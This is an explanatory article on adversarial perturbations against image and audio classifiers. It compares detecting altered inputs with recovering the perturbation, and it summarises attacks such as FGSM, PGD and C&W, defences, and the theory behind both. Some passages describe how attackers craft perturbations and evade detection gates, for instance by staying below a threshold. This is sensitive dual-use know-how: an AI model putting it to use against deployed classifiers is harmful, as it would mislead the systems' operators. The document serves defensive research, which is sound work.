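# How recovering adversarial perturbations and detecting adversarial images complement each other

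## What does it mean to detect an adversarial image, and what does it mean to recover the perturbation?

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture plus a small change that makes an image classifier give the wrong answer. For example, an attacker can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". Detecting an adversarial image means telling whether someone has tampered with it, while recovering the perturbation means working out what the attacker added, and therefore what the picture looked like before. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes the two as "complementary building blocks within a closed loop", since a detector can pick out images for recovery and the recovered change can help a detector.

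### The attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the small change to a picture that most increased a network's error, and found that a change made for one network could also fool another trained on different pictures. The subject is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same observation, that two pictures can look identical to people while a network gives them different answers.

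The clean image x is a long list of pixel values, f is the classifier, and δ is the perturbation. The attacker submits x' = x + δ. The attack algorithm takes the image, the classifier and an attack budget ε, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The system's operator receives an input z without knowing whether it is a clean x or an adversarial x'.

The budget is meaningful only with a way of measuring δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual choices. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. It can stay small when many pixels change a little. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that neither norm perfectly measures how similar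 images look to people.

*Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 1, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are on different scales. For example, changing all 3,072 pixel values of an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images, by 8/255 each gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the largest ℓ2 budget.

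Attackers also differ in their goals and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a label the attacker chose beforehand. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's full design and weights. Carlini and Wagner thought this a realistic assumption because an attacker who can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting images against the original classifier.

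*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why such small changes matter. For a linear unit with n weights of average magnitude m, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε.

### Six ways of choosing the perturbation

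The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from that argument, changes the image in one step. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the answer is wrong, and moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. The perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL). The panda is their example, with ε = 0.007. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints it with the classifier's confidence, which was 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after.

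Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and, after each step, projects the result back into the perturbation budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the loss always ended at similar values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

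The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than working within a fixed budget. It minimises ‖δ‖₂² plus a constant c times a penalty that stays high until the label changes. The size of δ therefore varies from picture to picture; Yao and colleagues put its average ℓ2 length on CIFAR-10 at about 0.33.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) has the same goal but is faster. It treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current picture, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats this until the label flips. Its perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

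A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools the classifier when added to most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that such perturbations exist. To find one, the attacker sets a limit on the size of δ and a target success rate, then goes through a training set, adding DeepFool steps to δ and trimming it back to the limit, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains.

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that researchers use to test defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD could fail because of its fixed step size and its usual loss function. They built two versions that avoid these faults, then added the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient. On 13 of the more than 50 published classifiers they tested, accuracy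 under attack was over 10% lower than the original papers had reported. They proposed the set as a minimum test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark.

These differences affect how well δ can be recovered. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, which produces a regular pattern. C&W and DeepFool change the image little more than is needed to flip the label, so there is a much smaller perturbation to recover.

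### Detection

A detector computes a score from an input z and flags z when the score passes a threshold, so the operator gets one yes-or-no answer per image. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), the score comes from a small network that branches off a layer of the classifier. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the operator reads as the probability that the input is adversarial. The researchers froze the classifier, made an adversarial version of every training image, and trained the branch to distinguish the two equally sized sets. Other detectors compute their scores from how badly a model reconstructs the input, or from unusual activity in the classifier's inner layers.

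Suppose a test uses 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean images, and the detector flags 900 of the adversarial images and 50 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly drawn adversarial image scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose, and detectors with the same AUC can have quite different true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

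### Recovery

A recovery model D takes the same input z and returns an estimate of the clean image, D(z). The perturbation estimate is z − D(z), which should be zero everywhere if z is clean. D is usually a denoising network trained on pairs of clean and adversarial images, though *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) tried plain JPEG compression for the reconstruction.

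Whether an estimate of δ is good depends on what the defender wants it for. One aim is to match the pixels of δ. Gong and colleagues measured this by the ℓ2 distance between D(x') and x, which equals the distance between the estimated perturbation and the true δ because x' = x + δ.

Another aim is to restore the right label. Gong and colleagues measured this with prediction alignment, which is how often the classifier gives an estimated image the same label as the true image it stands for. For clean images, they compared the labels of D(x') and x. For adversarial images, they added the estimated perturbation to the true clean image and checked whether the classifier gave the result the same wrong label as x', which tests whether the estimate can still fool the classifier. Alignment on clean images measures how often the classifier returns to its original label, which may have been wrong even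 before the attack.

The remaining aim is to learn about the attacker. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) used statistics of neighbouring pixels, without a recovery model, to separate untouched, FGSM and PGD images with a mean average precision of 0.978. They were less successful at estimating the attack's settings. PGD had run for 8, 12 or 16 steps, and their best estimates of the number of steps had a root-mean-square error of 3.42. If the three settings were equally common, answering "12" every time would have given a lower error of 3.27.

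Having the perturbation makes it much easier to identify which attack produced an image. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to say which of five attacks, if any, had produced a CIFAR-10 picture. It was right 57.5% of the time from the picture alone, and 94.2% of the time when it also had either the true perturbation or an estimate of it. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied set with 200 kinds of object, it was right 85.5% of the time with the estimate and 95.7% with the true perturbation. But these results are weak evidence that the estimates matched δ pixel by pixel, because the researchers trained the recovery model and the attack recogniser together, giving pixel error a weight of 0.01 and recognising the attack a weight of 1. Yao and colleagues later trained a network to infer the architecture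 type, kernel size, activation function and share of zeroed weights of the model the attacker had used to create the attack.

### An example with four pixels

For example, a grey image might have four pixels, x = (120, 80, 200, 60), on a scale from 0 to 255. A toy classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and outputs "dog" if the total is above 190 and "cat" otherwise. The total for x is 180, so the classifier outputs "cat". An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4, who can change each pixel by at most 4, chooses the perturbation δ = (+4, −4, +4, −4), which has an ℓ2 length of 8. The adversarial image is x' = (124, 76, 204, 56). Its total is 196, so the classifier outputs "dog".

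Suppose a recovery model returns D(x') = (122, 78, 202, 58). The perturbation estimate is then (+2, −2, +2, −2), which has the right sign in every entry but only half the true size.

A detector that uses the ℓ2 length of the estimated perturbation as its score gives this image a 4. If clean images usually score 1 or 2 and the threshold is 3, the detector flags the image even though the estimate misses half of the perturbation. If the recovery model also removes 4 units of ordinary texture from clean photographs, they score 4 too, and the score can't separate them from the adversarial image. Detection with this score depends on the gap between adversarial and clean scores, not on the accuracy of the estimate.

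Judged by pixels, the estimate is poor. It misses δ by an ℓ2 distance of 4, half of δ's whole length.

The classifier correctly labels D(x') "cat" again, but only because its total of 188 happens to fall below the boundary of 190. If the boundary were 185, the attack would work just as before, but 188 would fall on the "dog" side and the recovery would fail. Adding the half-size estimate to the clean image also gives (122, 78, 202, 58), the same image as D(x'). Since one image gets one label, an estimate of exactly half the true size can satisfy prediction alignment on the clean side or on the adversarial side, but not on both.

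The recovered perturbation would be fairly useful to someone investigating the attacker. Changes of equal size with mixed signs suggest a signed gradient step under an ℓ∞ budget, and the four signs match those of the classifier's weights, which is a clue to which model the attacker had. However, the investigator would estimate the budget as 2 when it was 4.

### Where the name comes from

Researchers call the recovery task "reverse engineering of deceptions", or RED, after a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In July 2020, DARPA invited proposals for techniques that automatically work out the "toolchain" behind an attack (the tools and processes that produced it), because this might help to identify the adversary, according to the notice in SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020). The notice covered adversarial images as well as falsified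 video, audio and text meant to deceive people.

Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the plan had two phases, first developing algorithms that identify toolchains and then building databases that store them at scale. DARPA hoped to eventually have methods that need only a few examples of an attack and can group unfamiliar attacks into families. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) relays the agency's reasoning that a slightly modified public tool suggests an attacker with enough skill to modify it, while a wholly unfamiliar one suggests high skill and significant resources.

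So the programme mainly sought knowledge about the attacker. It came closest to recovering pixels in an example about a doctored video, where the system would capture the altered data and compare it with the traces of known tools. In May 2022, DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a US Defense Department page, still described the programme's aim as toolchains and databases. Gong and colleagues, whose work the programme funded, gave the name its narrower technical sense, which is to estimate δ from an adversarial image and use that estimate to infer the true label and the part of the picture the attacker was exploiting.

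## Why does neither task make the other unnecessary?

Gong and colleagues described a closed loop in which detection and recovery help each other. A detector can run first and pass on the images it flags, so that the recovery model works on images that someone has probably altered. The recovery model can also help a detector, because recovery should barely change how the classifier treats a clean image but greatly change how it treats an adversarial one. Gong and colleagues used this idea to build a detector that compares attribution maps, which show how much each region of an image contributed to a label, before and after recovery.

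*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses the same signal in systems that check whether a voice belongs to a particular person. The researchers passed each recording through a purifier, a model meant to remove an attacker's noise, and flagged the recording if its verification score changed a lot. They set the threshold using only clean recordings, and this worked well with most of the purifiers they tried.

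### What each lacks alone

A flag marks an image as suspect, but it doesn't reveal the true label or the attacker's aim. The operator can refuse the image or ask a person to look at it, but when attacks are rare, this means losing or reviewing many clean images. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images are adversarial, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 adversarial images and 495 clean ones, so 84% of its flags are false alarms. An operator who refuses every flagged image loses all 495 clean ones. If the operator instead runs the flagged images through a recovery model that lowers accuracy on clean images by 2 percentage points, only about 10 of the 495 get a wrong label as a result.

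Refusing images also discards any useful information in the adversarial ones. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *DDAD* that this loss matters most where data are scarce, as with medical images of rare diseases.

A recovery model returns an image for every input, and it is usually trained as if every input had a perturbation to remove. Gong and colleagues, for example, never trained theirs on a clean image paired with itself. Because denoisers also remove some ordinary texture, the perturbation estimate is rarely zero, even for a clean image. The operator therefore needs a score and a threshold to decide whether an estimate is large or unusual enough to suggest an attack, and together these make a detector.

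### What recovery adds after a flag

Once a detector has flagged an image, the perturbation estimate can help to identify the attack. Gong and colleagues compared it with a library of known attacks, in four steps:

1. Run the suspect image z through the recovery model to get D(z) and the perturbation estimate z − D(z).
2. Run each known attack on D(z), which produces a set of new adversarial images.
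3. Run each of these through the recovery model as well, and take its perturbation estimate.
4. Choose the known attack whose estimate has the highest cosine similarity to the one from step 1.

The cosine similarity of two perturbations is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their ℓ2 lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their sizes. In the four-pixel example above, the estimate (+2, −2, +2, −2) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the true perturbation (+4, −4, +4, −4), so an estimate of half the right size would do no harm here. Step 3 also helps, because the estimates on both sides of the comparison then contain the recovery model's errors.

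Gong and colleagues illustrated the method with a single case, so its error rate is unknown. They ran PGD against AlexNet, a classifier that was not in their library, and the closest match was PGD against another classifier, VGG19. They attribute the match to the classifiers' similar designs, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones and no shortcuts between layers. But VGG16 was also in the library and has the same layout, so this doesn't explain why VGG19 was the closer match. They had also used VGG19 to guide the recovery model's training, which may have biased the estimates towards it.

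The estimate can also help infer traits of the model the attacker used. To train their network to do this, Yao and colleagues made adversarial images from 135 classifiers. In one test, all the classifiers shared a design called ResNet9, and the network had to infer the kernel size (the width of the patches the classifier's filters scan), the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) and the share of weights set to zero. Each trait had three possible values, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers gave the network the adversarial images, then the estimated perturbations, then the true perturbations. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10.

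| Attack | Adversarial image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
| C&W | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

For C&W, the network did little better than chance when given the adversarial image, but it was nearly always right when given the true perturbation. With the estimated perturbation, its accuracy was about halfway between the two. Square Attack was hard even with the true perturbation, probably because its random search leaves little information about the classifier in the perturbation.

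The estimates were much less useful when the perturbation was very small. On Tiny ImageNet, for PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the network was right 99.7% of the time when given the true perturbation but only 35.7% of the time when given the estimate, no better than when given the adversarial image. The true perturbation contained nearly all the information needed, but the recovery model failed to extract it.

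The network also has to be trained on similar attacks. When Yao and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another, it did well only if the two were closely related, such as two gradient-based ℓ∞ attacks. Training on four kinds of attack at once helped with most of the others, but not with Square Attack.

An operator who does learn these traits could switch to a classifier with different ones, since an attack built on one model works best against similar models. Yao and colleagues tested this. When the operator's classifier shared all three traits with the attacker's, it labelled none of the adversarial images correctly. Changing the activation function raised accuracy on these images to 50.1%, and changing all three traits raised it to 66.3%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91%.

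Neither method can replace a detector. The cosine comparison always returns the closest known attack, even for a clean photograph, and Yao and colleagues' network always returns a kernel size. An investigator who ran them on every input would get many reports of attacks that never happened. A recogniser with an extra "no attack" class, like the one Souri and colleagues trained, avoids this by also doing detection.

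### Could an operator simply recover every image?

An operator who only wants correct labels might skip detection and send every input through the recovery model. Classification would be a little less accurate on clean images, but every adversarial image would go through recovery, including those a detector would have missed.

Gong and colleagues ran a test that seems to support this. They applied recovery to an equal mix of adversarial images, clean images, and images with random noise. The classifier's accuracy rose from 63.08% to 89.11%, compared with 72.45% for an ordinary denoiser trained only to match pixels. They concluded that their method can handle clean images that a detector has flagged by mistake.

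But they reported only the overall accuracy, which could hide a loss of accuracy on the clean and noisy images. Suppose the classifier got every adversarial image wrong before recovery, as it did in their main dataset of successful attacks. If recovery then did no harm to the clean and noisy images, it must have corrected 78% of the adversarial ones. But it could also have corrected more of them, up to all of them, while lowering accuracy on the rest by up to about 11 points.

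Whether a loss on clean images matters depends on how many of the inputs are adversarial. Let p be that share. Let c be the accuracy that recovery costs on clean images, and g the accuracy that it gains on adversarial ones. Compared with no recovery at all, recovering everything changes overall accuracy by

pg − (1 − p)c.

With gating, where only flagged images go through recovery, the change is

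p × TPR × g − (1 − p) × FPR × c,

where TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates. Gating therefore wins when

(1 − p)(1 − FPR)c > p(1 − TPR)g.

The left side is the accuracy saved on clean images that skip recovery, and the right side is the accuracy lost on adversarial images that the detector misses.

For example, suppose that recovery lowers accuracy by 2 points on clean images and raises it by 70 points on adversarial ones, and that the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Gating then gives higher accuracy than recovering every image as long as p is below 1.9 / (1.9 + 3.5), or about 35%. The assumed loss on clean images is realistic for some systems; a defence called the perturbation rectifying network, for instance, loses 1–2%.

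| Share of adversarial inputs | Change from recovering everything | Change from gating |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10% | +5.2 points | +6.6 points |
| 35% | +23.2 points | +23.2 points |
| 50% | +34.0 points | +33.2 points |

If less than about 3% of the inputs are adversarial, applying recovery to all of them is worse than doing nothing. Above 35%, recovering everything is better than recovering only the images the detector flags, because the harm from missed adversarial images outweighs the benefit of leaving clean images alone. Gong and colleagues' mixture was one-third adversarial, which with these numbers is very close to the point where gating recovery with a detector stops making a difference, so a similar test would provide little evidence about whether a detector is useful.

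The 35% figure depends heavily on the detector. With a true positive rate of 99%, gating would be better up to 73%, but with a true positive rate of one-third, it would be better only up to about 4%. The calculation also assumes that the adversarial images the detector misses would have gained as much from recovery as the ones it catches. This may be wrong if the missed images tend to have the smallest perturbations.

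### Systems that detect first

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, built a system in which detection also guides the correction. The system uses input sensitivity, which is how strongly the classifier's loss responds to a small change in each pixel. C&W and DeepFool images are unusually sensitive because they lie just past the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change can alter the output a lot.

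This signal didn't work for PGD, whose perturbations are larger. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used only sensitivity was right about half the time on PGD images, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues added a second network that examines the image itself, and took the answer from whichever network was more confident. The combined detector was right at least 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 when attackers knew the classifier but not the defence, and at least 93% of the time when they built their attacks on a different classifier. But one targeted attack that took the defence into account succeeded every time.

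The sensitivity map also shows where to make corrections. When Li and colleagues blanked out the most sensitive 5% of pixels in adversarial images, the attacks' success rate fell from 100% to about 65%. Blanking out 10% was less effective because the missing pixels caused classification errors. Their final method replaces some of the most sensitive pixels with random values and uses a copy of the classifier retrained on images altered this way. The retrained copy is slightly worse on clean images, so they use it only for flagged images.

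The whole system labelled between 83% and 93% of images correctly, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for the unprotected classifier. The tests used equal mixes of clean and adversarial images from 20 ImageNet classes, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. The 50% figure suggests that the tests included only images the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so accuracy on ordinary images would be somewhat lower. It's also unclear how much the sensitivity map contributed to the correction. On CIFAR-10, the system corrected PGD images about as well as C&W images even though the map barely distinguished PGD images from clean ones, so much of the correction may have come from the retraining.

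Zhang and colleagues compared gating directly with recovering everything. Their detector takes a batch of 100 images and measures how far the batch as a whole differs from a reference set of clean images. If the difference is small, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise the whole batch goes through a denoiser first. (MagNet, an earlier system from 2017, threw away the images it flagged and cleaned up the rest.)

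On CIFAR-10, against an attacker who knew the full defence and had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, denoising every image gave 85.07% accuracy on clean images and 71.76% on adversarial ones. Denoising only the images that the detector flagged gave 94.16% on clean images and 67.53% on adversarial ones. The detector therefore raised clean accuracy by about 9 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by about 4. By the reasoning above, using it should give higher overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 68% of the images are adversarial.

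In practice, gating lost its advantage at a lower share of adversarial images than the earlier figures imply, because those figures come from batches that were all clean or all adversarial. In a mixed batch, the detector has to treat all 100 images the same way. When 20% of each batch was adversarial, gating gave 87.2% accuracy, while denoising everything would have given about 82.4%. At 50% adversarial, gating gave 77.8%, slightly below the 78.4% for denoising everything.

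The 87.2% accuracy with 20% adversarial images may also be too favourable. Clean images could have contributed at most 75.3 percentage points, so the classifier must have labelled at least 59% of the adversarial images correctly. Many of these batches must have skipped the denoiser, because accuracy would otherwise have been no higher than 82.4%. The adversarial images probably did so little damage because the attack designed them to get past the denoiser, and they worked poorly without it. An attacker who expected batches to pass as clean could target the classifier alone. If the batches did pass and every such attack succeeded, accuracy would fall to about 75%, and denoising every image would be the better choice.

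Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use purification both to detect adversarial recordings and to try to remove their perturbations. Their system protects classifiers that distinguish genuine from synthetic speech, and it judges one recording at a time. It first purifies each recording lightly and checks how much the classifier's score changes. If the change is unusually large compared with the changes for clean recordings, the system returns to the original recording and purifies it much more strongly. Otherwise, the classifier judges the unpurified original.

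The table gives the equal error rates they measured for one classifier, AASIST, with and without an ℓ∞ PGD attack on the fakes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the classifier accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings.

| Purification | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, on every recording | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Strong, on every recording | 6.3% | 24.4% |
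| Strong, on flagged recordings only | 2.3% | 9.3% |

The test under attack includes genuine recordings as well as altered fakes. Flagged fakes get the same strong purification in the second and third rows, so the drop from 24.4% to 9.3% must come mainly from leaving the genuine recordings alone. With a gate, the operator can use a stronger recovery model that would do too much damage if it ran on every input. The calculation above leaves out this advantage because it assumes the same recovery model with and without a gate.

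Gating also saves time. Strong purification took about 42 seconds per recording and light purification about 6. With gating, a clean recording took about 8 seconds on average.

The gate is weaker against an attacker who knows about it. For AASIST, the system flagged only 33% of altered recordings, down from 93%, because the attacker could keep the change in score just below the threshold. The error rate under this attack was 25.0%, compared with 26.7% for a system that purified every recording. But the test had only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so the difference amounts to about two of each.

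These newer systems purify inputs, which is not quite the same as recovering the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly weaken the perturbation or redirect its effect. The classifier may then give the right label, but what the purifier removed could be a poor estimate of δ and of little use for identifying the attack.

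Some systems adjust how much they purify each image without first deciding whether it is adversarial. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the image's content, so *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the amount of noise for each image separately.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) does something similar for vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Its method, DiffCAP, adds random noise to an image step by step until the model encodes two successive versions almost identically. Because the method compares two noisy versions, even a clean image gets some noise, whereas a detection gate would let it through unchanged. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025), which presents another purification method for these models, describes detection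 and purification as separate lines of research.

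## Is detection the easier of the two?

Gong and colleagues called detection "a relatively simpler problem" because even a rough distance between an image and its reconstruction can reveal an attack, whereas recovery has to produce the perturbation itself. When they trained a denoiser only to match pixels, its output restored the classifier's original label for just 42.8% of the adversarial images.

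Detection is easier when the defender knows the attacker's habits. But Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every attack up to a given perturbation size is about as hard to build as a classifier that can't be fooled.

### Many faint traces add up

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose the defender subtracts a smoothed copy of the photograph and keeps the residual. In a clean photograph the residual is ordinary texture, and this simple model treats each entry as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10/255. The attacker shifts every entry by +2/255 or −2/255, with signs that look random to the defender.

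The defender can detect the attack by adding up the squares of the residual's entries, which gives its energy. With entries in units of 1/255, the residual of a clean image has an average energy of 150,528 × 10², or about 15.05 million, with a standard deviation of about 55,000. The attack adds an average of 2² per entry, or about 602,000 in total, which is 11 standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the detector would make fewer than one error of either kind in ten million images.

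Recovery is much harder. The defender's best guess at each sign is the sign of that entry's residual, but the texture is five times as large as the shift and often determines the residual's sign. The guess is wrong 42% of the time, or about 63,000 times in one photograph. Minimising the squared error instead doesn't help much, because the best possible estimate still has 96% of the squared error of an estimate that is zero everywhere.

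The difference arises because the energy measurement pools all the entries, while each sign is estimated separately. If the perturbation has size d per entry, the texture has standard deviation σ, and there are n entries, the energy rises by (d²/σ²)√(n/2) standard deviations. This rise grows with the number of entries, but the chance of getting a sign wrong depends only on d/σ. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the same perturbation would raise the energy by only 1.6 standard deviations, and the signs would still be wrong 42% of the time.

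### Texture can hide the rise

The extra 602,000 is only 4% of the total energy, and photographs differ in texture by far more than that, as gravel and sky do. A clean photograph whose texture has a standard deviation of 10.2/255 instead of 10/255 has the same energy as the attacked one.

If the energy of clean photographs has a standard deviation of 4%, the attack moves the score by about one standard deviation instead of 11. The AUC is then about 0.76, and a detector with a false positive rate of 5% catches only 26% of adversarial images. Detection was easy in the first version of the example because the defender knew exactly how much texture to expect.

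Some knowledge of the perturbation would solve this problem. Suppose the defender guesses the perturbation's signs from another source, such as the classifier's gradient, and is right 55% of the time. The defender multiplies each residual by its guessed sign and adds up the results. If the guesses are unrelated to the image's texture, the sum is around zero for a clean image, however rough the texture is. For an adversarial image, the sum is 7.8 standard deviations higher. A very poor recovery of δ can therefore still make a good detector.

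Guessing the signs from the residual itself gets 58% of them right but loses this advantage. Multiplying a number by its own sign gives its absolute value, so the sum becomes another measure of total texture.

### Putting the estimate into the test

Statisticians have a standard way to detect a signal whose exact form they don't know, the generalised likelihood ratio test. An ordinary likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here "attack" and "no attack". The first hypothesis contains an unknown δ, so the test uses whichever allowed δ makes the data most probable:

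Λ(z) = max over δ of p(z | δ) / p(z | no attack).

The defender flags the input z if Λ(z) passes a threshold. Recovery therefore happens inside detection, as the step that finds the maximum.

In the Gaussian example, each entry of the most probable δ has the same sign as the corresponding residual r, and the logarithm of Λ is the sum of (|r| − 1)/50 over all entries. The attack raises this score by 10.2 standard deviations, nearly as much as it raises the energy, even though 42% of the estimated signs are wrong. The score has the same weakness to varying texture.

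Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, applied the test to adversarial perturbations to choose the right class rather than to detect attacks. In their model, an input is a known template for its class plus Gaussian noise plus a perturbation whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε. For each class, the defender subtracts the template from the input and clips every entry of the difference to between −ε and ε. The clipped difference is the estimated perturbation under that class. The attacker can't have caused the remainder, which is beyond the ε limit, so the defender sums the squares of its entries and chooses the class with the lowest total.

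In one of their settings, for example, with the noise left out, the template of class A has ten entries, a 2 followed by nine entries of 0.5, and the template of class B is its negative. With a budget of 1, the worst attack on an image of class A lowers every entry by 1, which gives a 1 followed by nine entries of −0.5. An undefended classifier that multiplies the input by A's template and adds up the products gets 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, so it wrongly picks B.

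The likelihood ratio test correctly chooses class A. Under A, the input differs from the template by −1 in every entry, which is within the attacker's budget, so the squared residual is 0. Under class B, the first entry differs by 3. The attacker could account for only 1 of that, which leaves a residual of 2 and a squared residual of 4. The perturbation estimated under A equals the true one.

Puranik and colleagues compared the test with the minimax classifier for two classes. The minimax classifier has the lowest possible error under the worst attack. The test performed nearly as well when there were many entries, and it performed better when the attacker used less than the full budget. The minimax classifier always ignores entries whose template value is smaller than ε, because the attacker could flip their signs. The test keeps these entries and estimates the attacker's actual perturbation.

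Photographs of dogs have no single template, so in practice a learned recovery model has to produce the estimate, without the guarantees that come with known distributions.

### When the operator wants both answers

Radar engineers have to decide whether a target is present and estimate where it is. Moustakides, Jajamovich and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Detection and Estimation*, showed that the best detector followed by the best estimator isn't always the best combination. They limited the rates of false alarms and misses, and measured the average estimation error over the cases where the system correctly reported a target. A system that is allowed to miss a few more targets can lower this error by not reporting those it would locate badly.

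When the limit on false alarms matters, their best rule reports a target if

L × (λ − C) > γ,

where L is the likelihood ratio, C is the expected error of the best estimate, and λ and γ are constants set by the permitted error rates. A signal can therefore be strong and still go unreported because the estimate would be poor. In their simulations, a small loss of detection power gave much better estimates.

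An operator worried about attacks is unlikely to want to let an image through because its perturbation is hard to reconstruct. Moustakides and colleagues offer a second design that suits this case better. It first detects at full power, then uses a separate test to label each estimate as reliable or unreliable. In the Gaussian example with known texture, this design would flag the photograph and mark its estimate as unreliable. The operator would know about the attack and know not to use the estimate to identify the attacker.

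The theory requires the probability distributions of clean and altered inputs, which nobody has for photographs. It also applies only when the operator needs both detection and estimation. Moustakides and colleagues say it can't give the best scheme for someone who estimates the unknown signal only as a step toward detection.

### A detector that no attack can beat

The attacks discussed so far follow a known method. Tramèr considered an attacker who can choose any perturbation within the budget and asked how often a system could resist the attack.

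The system either labels an input or rejects it. Its "robust risk with detection" at distance ε is the share of clean images x for which at least one of two things goes wrong:

- the system doesn't give x its correct label, and rejecting x counts as a failure;
- some image within distance ε of x gets a wrong label without being rejected.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. The second is very strict, because a single successful perturbation makes the image count as a failure, no matter how many others the system catches.

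Tramèr proved that anyone with such a system can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is just as robust, but at distance ε/2. For an input z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Give z to the system. If the system accepts z, use its label.
2. If the system rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, such as the nearest, and use the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

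Suppose the original system is robust on a clean image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to z. If the system accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of z, because x is one. The search may find a different image a, but a is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x. Since the system accepted a, the label it gave must be correct.

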